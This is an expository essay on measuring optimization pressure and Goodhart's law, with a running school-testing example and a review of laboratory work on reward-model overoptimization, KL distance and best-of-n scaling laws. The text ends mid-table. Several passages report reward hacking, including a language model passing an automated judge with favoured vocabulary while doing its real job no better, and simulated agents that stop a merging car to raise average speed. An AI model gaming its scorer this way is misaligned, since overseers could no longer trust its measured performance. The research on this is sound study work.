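# Measuring optimization pressure on a society-wide metric

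## Proxy, target, gap and pressure

Governments, firms and computer programs often use numbers to stand in for things that are harder to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, lists test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for research. Such a number is useful as long as it rises and falls with what it stands for. When people start working to raise the number itself, that link can break, so that test scores rise while pupils know no more than before.

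The gap between a proxy and its target depends partly on how hard people push to improve the proxy, which researchers call optimization pressure. An AI laboratory can put a figure on this pressure for one model in training, but there is no agreed figure for a metric that a whole country pursues, with thousands of schools or firms pushing for their own reasons.

### A test that stands for learning

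Suppose a state tests every twelve-year-old in mathematics each spring and pays schools a bonus that grows with their average score. The score is the proxy, or metric, which is the quantity that someone measures and rewards. The target is what the state wants, which is for children to learn mathematics. The gap is the difference between the level the proxy shows and the actual level of the target, with both on one stated scale.

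Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the gap as proxy minus target and warns that it changes with the proxy's units, so gaps from unrelated tests can't be compared until someone calibrates them. School testing has had this problem for years. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, point out that comparisons between two tests often mix up the trend with the choice of pass mark or scoring scale. A small gain in learning moves the pass rate much more when many pupils are just under the pass mark than when few are.

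Nobody can observe learning directly, so the state needs a second test as an audit measure, meaning an independent measure of the target with no reward attached. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes national test, serves this purpose. Jacob (2009), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared state results with it and found considerable "test score inflation" in several states, meaning that scores rose faster on the high-stakes test than on the low-stakes one. Audit tests also have weaknesses, and one response is to plant audit questions inside the high-stakes test. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* covers three pilot studies of this approach in mathematics, in which the planted questions worked as expected even though the design was biased against finding inflation.

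The gap between proxy and target at a single date is not very informative. If the state test overstates every pupil's achievement by exactly ten points, it still ranks pupils and schools correctly, and Wahi shows that picking the highest scorers under such a proxy does no systematic harm. The gap deserves attention when it grows as people try harder to raise scores.

An overoptimization curve shows this gap growing by plotting the proxy and the target against some measure of pressure. Typically, the target rises at first, then stalls or falls while the proxy keeps rising. Early bonuses might get schools to teach more mathematics, which raises both the state score and the audit score. Once the easy improvements run out, schools turn to drilling pupils on the format of the questions. The state score keeps rising while the audit score levels off, and the audit score may fall if the drilling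 displaces real lessons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots curves of this shape for language models optimized against an automatic scorer.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, test scores tracked learning in the years when nobody was paid for them.

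Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper *‘Improving ratings’* (online since 2009) is about the auditing of British universities. By "target" she means a score that someone has to hit. In the vocabulary above, that score is the proxy, and the target is the learning.

Goodhart described a tendency, and it has many exceptions. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents on imperfect proxy rewards in a wide range of small artificial worlds and measured how the true reward changed as optimization pressure increased. The true reward ended below its earlier peak in only 19.3% of the experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that stronger optimization does not always hurt the target, and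 that the effect depends on the measure, the options available to the optimizer and the environment.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms that can break the relationship between proxy and target into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. A pupil's score is part learning and part luck, so anyone who picks the top scorers picks some lucky ones. Gao and colleagues give the arithmetic for the case where learning and luck are independent and both follow bell curves. With average luck at zero and an average score of $\mu$, a pupil who scores $s$ has an expected level of learning of

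$$\mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{V_L}{V_L+V_N}$$

where $V_L$ is the variance of learning and $V_N$ the variance of luck. If the two variances are equal, a pupil 40 points above average on the test is on average only 20 points above in learning. That is disappointing, but learning still rises with the score. Noise of this well-behaved sort can never make a curve turn down, so a curve that does turn down is evidence of something else. One candidate is noise with a "heavy tail", where enormous errors are not so rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the errors have a heavier tail than the goal does, proxy and goal can become negatively correlated among the top values. Imagine that a few average pupils got hold of the exam paper. A moderately high cut-off still picks out good mathematicians. A very high one picks out the pupils with the paper.

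Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the target no longer holds. Among ordinary schools, the better-taught ones score higher. But schools with near-perfect averages may be of a different kind, for instance ones that excuse weak pupils from the test.

Causal failure requires someone to intervene. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores rise for reasons other than mathematical ability. If the teacher alters the marks, the marks no longer depend on that ability at all. Adversarial failure also involves a second party with its own aims, which sees the metric a regulator has set and changes its behaviour in response. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that altering the marks is a causal failure if the teacher is using them to guide decisions, and an adversarial one if the teacher is responding to someone else's incentive.

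Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failure, so a measure of optimization pressure has to count selection as well as incentives. A state that closes its low-scoring schools and expands its high-scoring ones will run into both kinds of failure even if no teacher changes a lesson, yet a measure that counts only bonuses would put the pressure in that state at zero.

### Three meanings of pressure

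Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of these effects depends on the amount of "power" directed at the proxy, but they don't give a unit for power. Neth's graph of proxy failure has "optimization power" on the horizontal axis, without a scale. This fits his results, which concern where optimization ends up in the long run and don't imply anything about how fast it gets there.

Papers that give a unit for optimization pressure use different ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a budget for how far a model may drift from its starting behaviour. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the size of the top-scoring fraction kept, where a smaller fraction means more pressure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses how loosely constraints bind an agent. Karwowski and colleagues say they need "a way to quantify optimisation pressure", choose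 two, and check that their main results hold under both.

Outside the laboratory the phrase covers at least three different things. It can mean what someone applies: bonus money, tutoring hours, computing time, the threat of closure. It can mean how far behaviour has moved from where it was. And it can mean how far the proxy has risen. People slide between these because they usually travel together, but they don't have to. Here are three schools with invented figures, all under the same bonus scheme:

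| School | Bonus on offer per teacher | Weekly lesson hours changed | Rise in state score | Rise in audit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgrove | $2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Birch Lane | $2,000 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Canal Street | $2,000 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

At Ashgrove the teachers never believed the money would come and carried on as before. Birch Lane rebuilt its mathematics programme and got a small but real gain. Canal Street bought a booklet of past questions and drilled its pupils for an hour a week.

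The three schools rank differently depending on how pressure is measured. They tie on money applied, Birch Lane changed its behaviour by far the most, and Canal Street's score rose the most. The gap that opened was 2 − 2 = 0 points at Birch Lane, 10 − 0 = 10 at Canal Street and 0 at the other school. Plotted against hours changed, the gap is zero at zero hours, ten points at one hour and zero again at six, which would imply that a little pressure is harmful and a lot is not. Plotted against money, all three schools sit at the same point on the axis but have two different gaps.

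Wahi reports a real case similar to Canal Street. Revising a language model's written instructions raised the share of its explanations that an automated judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started using vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but it was no better at identifying defects, which was its actual job. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect, since a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially while a long addition does almost nothing.

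The score can also rise without any optimization pressure, because the examiners set an easier exam or richer families moved into the district.

### Four tests for a pressure axis

A pressure axis is any measurable stand-in for optimization pressure that is plotted on the horizontal axis of a graph, such as hours, dollars or years. A good one has to pass four tests.

The first is direction, meaning that the axis should rise whenever pressure rises. People can often check this without measuring pressure, because they can agree on which of two cases involves more of it without agreeing on a number. If the state doubles the bonus and changes nothing else, the pressure on the score has gone up, and an axis that doesn't rise has failed. An axis can also fail by moving when pressure hasn't changed. For example, a school that rearranges its sports timetable changes its behaviour without putting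 any pressure on the mathematics score. Gao and colleagues raise this objection to KL distance, the standard laboratory measure of how far a model's behaviour has moved, because some changes to a model increase KL distance without improving either the proxy or the true score.

The pressure axis should also be independent, meaning that someone can read it without knowing the gap. If an inspector judges how hard a school was gaming the test by how far its state score has risen above its audit score, the inspector has just measured the gap again, and the curve will slope upward whatever the school did. The rise in the proxy is an awkward case. Anyone can read it without an audit, but it is also one of the two numbers that make up the gap, so an easy test moves a school both right and up, and some of the slope comes from the arithmetic alone.

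Attribution is the question of whether the axis tracks pressure on this metric or just change in general. Over ten years, schools get new textbooks, software and head teachers. A count of tutoring hours would rise alongside these changes, and it would include hours that parents buy for reading or music. The size of a bonus tied to the mathematics score tracks pressure on that score much better, because it falls to zero when nobody is paying for the score.

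Comparability is probably the hardest requirement for a measure of optimization pressure to meet. One unit should mean the same amount of pressure whatever its source. A teacher seeking a bonus, a tutoring company paid by results and a program that selects exercises for their effect on scores all push up the same test scores, but there is no obvious way to convert dollars of bonus into hours of computing. Comparison is difficult even in controlled experiments. Gao and colleagues found that two ways of optimizing against the same scorer used very different amounts of KL distance, and they advise against using KL distance to compare methods.

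### Gradual or sudden

The shape of the history depends on the choice of axis. Suppose the bonus starts at $100 per teacher and rises by $100 a year to $400 in year four, and then a new governor raises it to $2,000 in year five. If every $100 widens the gap by one point, the gap over the five years is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 points.

Plotted against time, the gap changes little for four years and then jumps in year five. It grows in a straight line when plotted against the size of the bonus, and year five stands out only because the state raised the bonus so much that year. Both plots are accurate, but they support different forecasts. If the bonus goes to $2,100 next year, the bonus plot implies a gap of 21 points, while extending the time plot suggests another jump.

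Some failures are abrupt. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, describes how extremal failure may be invisible under weak optimization and then appear with little or no warning once optimization is strong enough. If teachers start altering answer sheets only when the bonus passes $1,000, the gap jumps at that point. Stretching or squeezing the axis can straighten a bend in the curve, but it can't remove a jump. A statewide average can still hide the jump if schools hear about the trick one at a time, because the average gap then rises over several years and looks like a gradual failure.

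An official who has only the plot by year will look for a cause in year five, and may well blame the textbook introduced that autumn. The plot by dollars points to the bonus, and shows that it was already causing a one-point loss in year one.

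## How laboratories measure optimization

AI researchers avoid most of the official's difficulty in distinguishing a bonus from a textbook because they build the whole situation themselves. They choose the proxy, decide what counts as the target, and keep a copy of the system from before optimization. They usually measure pressure by how far the optimized system has moved from that copy.

### A model in place of the human judge

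Developers often improve a language model by training it to get high scores from a reward model, a second program that rates answers. The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, so its score is a proxy for their judgement. To find where the proxy goes wrong, researchers would have to have people judge the optimized answers at every level of optimization, which is expensive.

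In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced human judges with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. These smaller models were the proxies. A language model then optimized its answers against one of the proxies while the gold model scored the same answers. Because the language model was never rewarded for its gold score, that score served as both the target and a perfect audit measure, which education ministries have never had.

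The team optimized in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model in many small steps, each of which makes high-scoring answers more likely. For both methods, the researchers shifted the scores so that the unoptimized model averaged zero.

This design sacrifices some realism. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further gap between the labels and what people really want, which their experiment can't show because it defines the labels as the truth. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture and may share blind spots.

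### KL distance

A policy is a system's rule for choosing its outputs, written as a probability for each possible output. KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the policy after optimization, $\pi$, with the policy before it, $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum runs over every possible output $y$, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a certain question half the time before training and nine times in ten afterward. Its KL distance from the original model is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats.

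The word "distance" is slightly misleading, because KL divergence depends on the direction of the change. Suppose a model chooses between two answers. Going from a 90% chance of picking the first answer to a 50% chance is a change of about 0.51 nats, while the reverse is about 0.37. Anyone computing a KL distance therefore has to specify which policy came first.

KL also roughly quadruples when a small shift doubles. If the share of "yes" answers moves from 50% to 55%, the KL distance is about 0.005 nats, and if it moves to 60%, about 0.020. For this reason Gao and colleagues plot their results against $d$, the square root of KL, which roughly doubles when a small shift doubles.

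For best-of-n nobody has to estimate the distance, because a formula gives it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If all the answers a model could write are ranked by proxy score, each has a position $u$ between 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of $n$ answers falls near the top, with probability density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL distance is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over the chosen answers. The average of $\log u$ over those answers is $-1/n$, so the KL distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

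| Answers drawn (n) | KL distance in nats | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The formula doesn't depend on the content of the answers, but it relies on the model having a great many distinct answers with no ties in score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an upper bound that is exact only under some assumptions. For example, if a model can give just two answers, each half the time, drawing a thousand and keeping the best produces the better answer practically always. The true KL distance is then $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91.

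### Two fitted laws and a forecast

With $d$ on the horizontal axis, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves described the gold score $R$, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for the two methods, and under reinforcement learning a single value of $a$ worked for proxies of every size. Both curves rise at first, at a rate that depends on $a$, and later fall because of the $b$ term. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gold score is $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but that is the value of $d$ at the peak.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold score is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

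With made-up coefficients of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2$, which is 4 nats, or about 147 draws. By $d = 4$, which is 16 nats, or about 24 million draws, the model is back to the quality it started with. Plotted against the number of draws, this decline would look very slow.

There is a mathematical reason for the score to rise with $d$ and not with KL. Aminian and colleagues show that the gain in average reward can't exceed the largest possible reward times $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so the score can rise at most in proportion to $d$. The reinforcement learning law violates this bound near the origin, where its slope is infinite, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there. They tried forms that behave better at the origin, but one extrapolated worse and another needed an extra coefficient.

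The best evidence for the best-of-n law is that it predicted new data. The team chose its form after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. The law then predicted the gold scores well in an experiment with up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats. Few claims about Goodhart's law have been tested this way. However, the second experiment reached only about 30% further in $d$, even though it used up to sixty times as many draws.

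The coefficients that varied with the size of the proxy did so smoothly, which let the team predict peak scores for proxies of different sizes. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter model and a 1.2-billion-parameter model reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

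The researchers couldn't describe the proxy score well. It looked linear in $d$, but a straight line fitted it badly, and their fits underestimated it at larger distances. The laws therefore predict the target score, but predicting the gap between the two scores would also require predicting the proxy.

These curves are smooth partly because they average over many questions. On the single riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher, but its gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. A country going through a reform has one history, so it is more like one riddle than an average over hundreds.

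### Why KL cannot compare methods

Gao and colleagues got clean, repeatable results when they used KL distance within one method. They warn that it can't be used to compare methods, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning build up KL at very different rates. Best-of-n adds about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in draws, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also takes far more KL to bring the gold score to its peak and then to lower it.

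Reinforcement learning probably produces more KL than best-of-n because it changes the model repeatedly, and some of those changes have nothing to do with the score. Best-of-n only picks among answers sampled from the starting model. Gao and colleagues add that a very small, well-aimed change can also transform a model's behaviour while barely increasing KL.

When the researchers plotted the results against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. However, reinforcement learning had a wider gap between proxy and gold scores early on, and later reached a higher peak gold score.

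A single method can also look different on the two axes. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance without measurably improving the gold score. The penalized runs therefore look worse when gold score is plotted against proxy score, but no different when it is plotted against KL distance. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

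Some methods train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without building a reward model first, so they have no proxy score to plot. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, had GPT-4 judge the summaries, and varied how far each model could drift from its starting point. Quality rose and then fell as KL increased, as in the earlier work. With a loose limit on drift, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

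The reinforcement learning law fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the law. Gao and colleagues had found that same formula for best-of-n, so these results aren't enough to choose between the two laws. They do show that how well a quadratic fits depends greatly on whether optimization is measured by KL or by $d$, since the two give very different curves.

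### Four other laboratory axes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), published before KL became the standard choice, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt measured optimization by what an agent can do. They defined optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and they widened that range in four ways. Across their experiments, agents controlled cars in simulated traffic, set distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic, and played the Atari game Riverraid.

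| Axis | What the researchers changed | Where | Result as the axis rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Number of parameters, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 | All four settings | True reward fell for five of nine proxies |
| Training steps | Length of training | Riverraid | True reward rose with the proxy, then fell |
| Action resolution | How finely the agent could set a car's acceleration | Traffic | Proxy roughly flat, true reward fell |
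| Observation quality | Share of the population tested for infection | Epidemic | Proxy roughly flat, true reward fell slightly |

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies by varying model size, and they checked each of the three other axes in one setting. Five of the proxies led to a lower true reward. For four of those five, the decline was what they call a phase transition, a sharp drop that comes with a qualitative change in the agent's behavior.

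The clearest case involves cars merging onto a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small models learned to merge without disturbing other drivers much. Above a certain size, models learned to stop the merging car altogether, a change that nothing in the smaller models' results had indicated. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the average commute got much longer because the merging car stayed stopped.

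These results complicate the choice of axis because a proxy can be harmless on one axis and harmful on another. Both Riverraid proxies count as harmless by model size. But when the researchers varied training time on what appears to be one of those proxies, the one that penalized jerky movement too little, longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

In the traffic and epidemic checks, the proxy score hardly moved although the true reward fell. Plotting those runs against the proxy score, a method that worked well for Gao and colleagues, would make the true reward appear to fall while optimization pressure barely changed.

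Pan and colleagues also tested whether harmful policies could be detected by their distance from a trusted policy. They measured how differently each policy acted from the trusted one, using measures related to KL, and checked whether the most distant policies were the harmful ones. Random guessing would score 50%, and each measure scored below 60% on at least one task. On the epidemic task, the average distance scored 45%, while the range of distances over the simulation, computed in a slightly different way, scored 88%. The tests were small, with 10 to 23 policies per task.

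### Other shapes the curve can take

All the curves so far rise, or at least hold steady, before they fall, but other shapes are possible. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four for methods such as best-of-n: the target can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. They call the point where improvement turns into decline the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the proxy and the KL distance keep rising while the target falls.

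A small calculation by Wahi shows how the same optimizer can produce two of these shapes. A system has five possible outputs with fixed probabilities and fixed true values, and its average true value is 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Best-of-n against that proxy first raises the average true value to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as more draws make one of the rare outputs nearly certain to be selected. Another proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless, so optimizing against it lowers the true value from the start. The number of draws and the KL formula are the same in both cases, so neither can be used to tell which curve a system is on.

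Khalaf and colleagues also prove a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point. They state it for any bounded target, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if the proxy ranks it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top thousandth, and 0 otherwise. One draw gives an average of 0.40, and the best of three gives 0.61. The best of fifty gives only 0.05, because the winner nearly always falls between the 90th percentile and the top thousandth. With 10,000 draws, the winner almost always comes from the top thousandth and the average is close to 1, so the curve has two turning points.

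The theorem applies when the target changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows whether the target meets this condition, so a decline in the target doesn't guarantee that more pressure will lower it further.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a program that finds the hacking threshold and stops there. It needs true scores as well as proxy scores for a sample of answers. Again, the audit measure makes the curve readable, whatever is on the horizontal axis.

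### How much distance a proxy can bear

The peak's position depends on how much the proxy has learned about the target. Gao and colleagues had seen that more training data gave better gold scores, but found no clean rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, proposes one. If the proxy learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, the best gain available grows roughly as

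$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Moving further helps as long as the KL distance $K$ is less than $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, the comparisons contain no more useful information, and further movement risks overoptimization. Each extra nat of useful distance therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. This also means that two systems at the same KL distance can be on opposite sides of the peak if their proxies are based on different numbers of comparisons.

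To test the rule, the three researchers repeated the 2022 design with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws, and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxies, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of $M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself.

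Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, though, and it fit slightly better for the smallest proxy when the researchers added noise to the comparisons. So the experiment strongly supports slow, logarithmic growth, but supports the exact square root less strongly. The researchers leave human judges and policy training to later work.

Distance can still put an upper limit on how much the gap has changed. Suppose the proxy's error on any single output lies within a range of width $W$. Wahi points out that the gap can then change by at most $W\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. If $W$ is 1, a system that has moved 0.02 nats can't have changed its gap by more than 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the full range of the error, so it no longer rules anything out.

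An upper limit on the gap doesn't determine its size, as Wahi shows with an example of three outputs. The system starts by choosing each output a third of the time. All three are worthless, but the proxy gives the second one full marks, so the gap starts at 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 moves the system 0.280 nats from its starting point and shrinks the gap to 0.15. Changing them instead to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 moves it only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as far, but widens the gap to 0.40.

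A one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour a lot, so limiting the length of a prompt edit doesn't limit KL distance. Laboratories have to measure the behaviour itself.

### What KL distance needs

The laboratory results depend on three conditions that are easy to miss because the experimenters set them up in advance. The reference policy, which is the system before optimization, must be available to sample for comparison at any time. The proxy must stay the same while the system optimizes against it. The experiment must also involve only one policy, so that "how far it moved" has a single answer. The invented school system does not fully meet any of these conditions.

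No copy of the schools from before the bonus exists to serve as a reference. The year before the bonus began is an imperfect substitute, because schools were already preparing for tests then and would have changed somewhat even without the bonus. If schools now use a tutoring program that didn't exist before, its reference probability is zero and, as Wahi notes, the KL distance is infinite.

Analysts can get around this by assigning a small probability to things that never happened, but the result depends on the probability they choose. Suppose the program now takes up one lesson in 10,000. It adds about 0.0007 nats to the total if the analyst assumes it took up one in 10 million before, and about 0.0012 nats if the analyst assumes one in a billion.

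Exam boards also revise their tests, partly in response to what schools do. Gao and colleagues worked out what such revision might do in their own setting, where developers periodically retrain the proxy on fresh judgements. If the reinforcement learning law holds, and a system covers distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new proxy at each, its final gold score is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single proxy. With $b = 0.25$ and $d = 2$, using four stages instead of one adds about 0.7. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions that Gao and colleagues set out, but it shows that the outcome depends on more than total distance when the proxy changes along the way.

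A state also has many policies. Suppose every school spends half its mathematics hours on drills and half on projects. After the bonus, half of the schools go to 90% drills and the other half to 10%. Each school has moved 0.37 nats, like the model that learned to answer "yes". The state still spends half its hours on each, so an analyst with only statewide data gets a distance of zero. Pooling schools of fixed size can hide movement but can't create it. If some schools close or shrink, the pooled figure can move even though no school has changed its lessons.

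### Before and after in scientific abstracts

A society does leave records of its behaviour, and it's tempting to compute a KL distance from records made before and after some change. Scientific abstracts are a good case to think through, because there are millions of them and ChatGPT has a known release date, in November 2022. Suppose an analyst wants to know how hard scientists have used chatbots to polish their abstracts for reviewers, and decides to measure how far the vocabulary has moved. These figures are invented:

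| Kind of word | Per 1,000 words, 2021 | Per 1,000 words, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ornate words that chatbots favour | 1 | 4 |
| Words about the pandemic | 6 | 2 |
| All other words | 993 | 994 |

The KL distance from 2021 to 2024 is 0.0043 nats per word. It would have been 0.0025 if only the ornate words had changed, taking their extra share from the other words, and 0.0018 if only the pandemic words had changed. So about two fifths of the measured distance comes from scientists writing less about Covid, which has no connection with chatbots or with pleasing reviewers. The formula adds up every change in the distribution and cannot separate out the changes made in pursuit of the proxy.

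A second difficulty is the unit. Laboratories report KL per answer, and an abstract is more like an answer than a single word is. If an abstract has 250 words and each word is independent of the rest, the KL distance per abstract is 250 times the distance per word, or 1.09 nats. Best-of-7 has the same KL distance, but this doesn't mean that scientists now write seven abstracts and submit the best one. The figure of 1.09 also depends on the words being independent, which they certainly aren't.

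A finer count of words might separate chatbot style from changes of topic, but it would also add noise. For example, two samples of a million words each, drawn from an unchanged literature with a vocabulary of 10,000 about equally common words, would differ by about 0.01 nats per word by chance alone. That is more than twice the whole shift in the invented example.

The analyst could also treat the distance between two earlier years as normal drift, which helps if those years were ordinary. The change from 2018 to 2021 includes the start of the pandemic, so using it as the baseline would overstate normal drift and might lead the analyst to conclude that chatbots had changed nothing.

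## When a curve is smooth and when it is abrupt

In the invented five-year bonus scheme, the same five gaps formed a sudden break when plotted by year and a straight line when plotted by dollars. To choose between such plots, an official has to know which features of a curve come from the data and which come from the spacing of the horizontal axis, and calculus gives an exact way to tell them apart.

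### Slope and the speed of pressure

A bend is a change in a curve's slope. A jump is a break where the gap has clearly different values on the two sides of a single point. Suppose the gap is 4 points at a $400 bonus and 20 points at a $2,000 bonus. If the gap widens a little with every extra dollar, the curve has a slope everywhere, however steep, and no jump. If the gap stays at 4 points for every bonus below $1,000 and is 20 points for every bonus from $1,000 up, the curve has a jump at $1,000.

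Relabelling an axis means replacing its variable with a continuous, strictly increasing function of that variable. For example, dollars can become square roots of dollars, and KL distance can become $d$. If the bonus climbs steadily, the date is also a relabelling of the bonus, because later dates always have higher bonuses.

Write $G$ for the gap, $p$ for pressure and $t$ for time. The chain rule gives the slope over time:

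$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{dG}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The first factor is how sensitive the gap is to pressure, and the second is how fast pressure grows. In the bonus scheme, sensitivity stays at one point per $100, so the sudden rise in year five comes entirely from the growth in pressure.

Curvature mixes the two factors more thoroughly:

$$\frac{d^2G}{dt^2} = \frac{d^2G}{dp^2}\left(\frac{dp}{dt}\right)^2 + \frac{dG}{dp}\cdot\frac{d^2p}{dt^2}$$

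If a gap widens at an increasing rate, each extra dollar may be doing more harm than the last, or the dollars may only be arriving faster. A plot by year can't distinguish these explanations.

A curve can also flatten because pressure has stopped growing. When Gao and colleagues applied a strong KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the KL distance rose and then levelled off, and so did the gold score. Such a run has only stopped earlier along the same curve of gold score against KL distance, but a plot by training step makes it look as if the proxy had become safe to optimize.

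### What survives a new axis

Relabelling the horizontal axis moves the points of a curve left or right without changing their order or height, so any feature that depends only on order and height stays the same. If schools began drilling before the audit score turned down, that order holds on every axis. Rising parts of the curve still rise, and exactly flat parts stay flat. If the target has a peak, it has the same height and occurs at the same proxy score on every axis.

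A jump in the curve remains after a continuous relabelling of the axis, because the relabelling keeps nearby points close together. Bonuses just under and just over $1,000 are still neighbours on the new axis, so the gap still jumps there.

Changing the scale of an axis can change a curve's slope and curvature, as well as the distance between two events. It can also move the "knee", where the curve seems to turn a corner, because people find the knee by looking at slopes.

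Plotting the gap against a quantity that itself jumps can hide a jump in the gap, so it does more than relabel the axis. Suppose the number of teachers who alter answer sheets goes from 0 to 300 as the bonus passes $1,000, and the gap jumps at the same point. On a plot of the gap against the number of cheating teachers, the points on either side of the break lie 300 teachers apart, and a sloping line joins them easily. The jump in cheating explains the jump in the gap if an inspector can count the cheating teachers without looking at the gap. If the inspector infers their number from the gap, the line is smooth by construction.

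### One curve on four axes

The best-of-n law from Gao and colleagues gives a curve that is easy to compute at every point. With illustrative coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the target is $R = d\,(1 - 0.2\,d)$. The last two rows of the table extend the law past the 60,000 draws that Gao and colleagues tested.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL distance in nats | d | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
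| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 (peak) | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 3.24 | 1.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The number of draws, its logarithm, the KL distance and $d$ are the same quantity on different scales. On every scale, the target rises to 1.25 and then falls to 1.02 at a million draws, but almost everything else about the plot changes from one scale to another. The next table locates the knee with a common rule, which places it at the point where the curve is farthest from the straight line joining its two ends.

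| Horizontal axis | Peak, as a share of the axis width | Draws at the knee | Decline near the right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.14% | about 1,290 | Flattening |
| log n | 52% | about 74 | Steepening |
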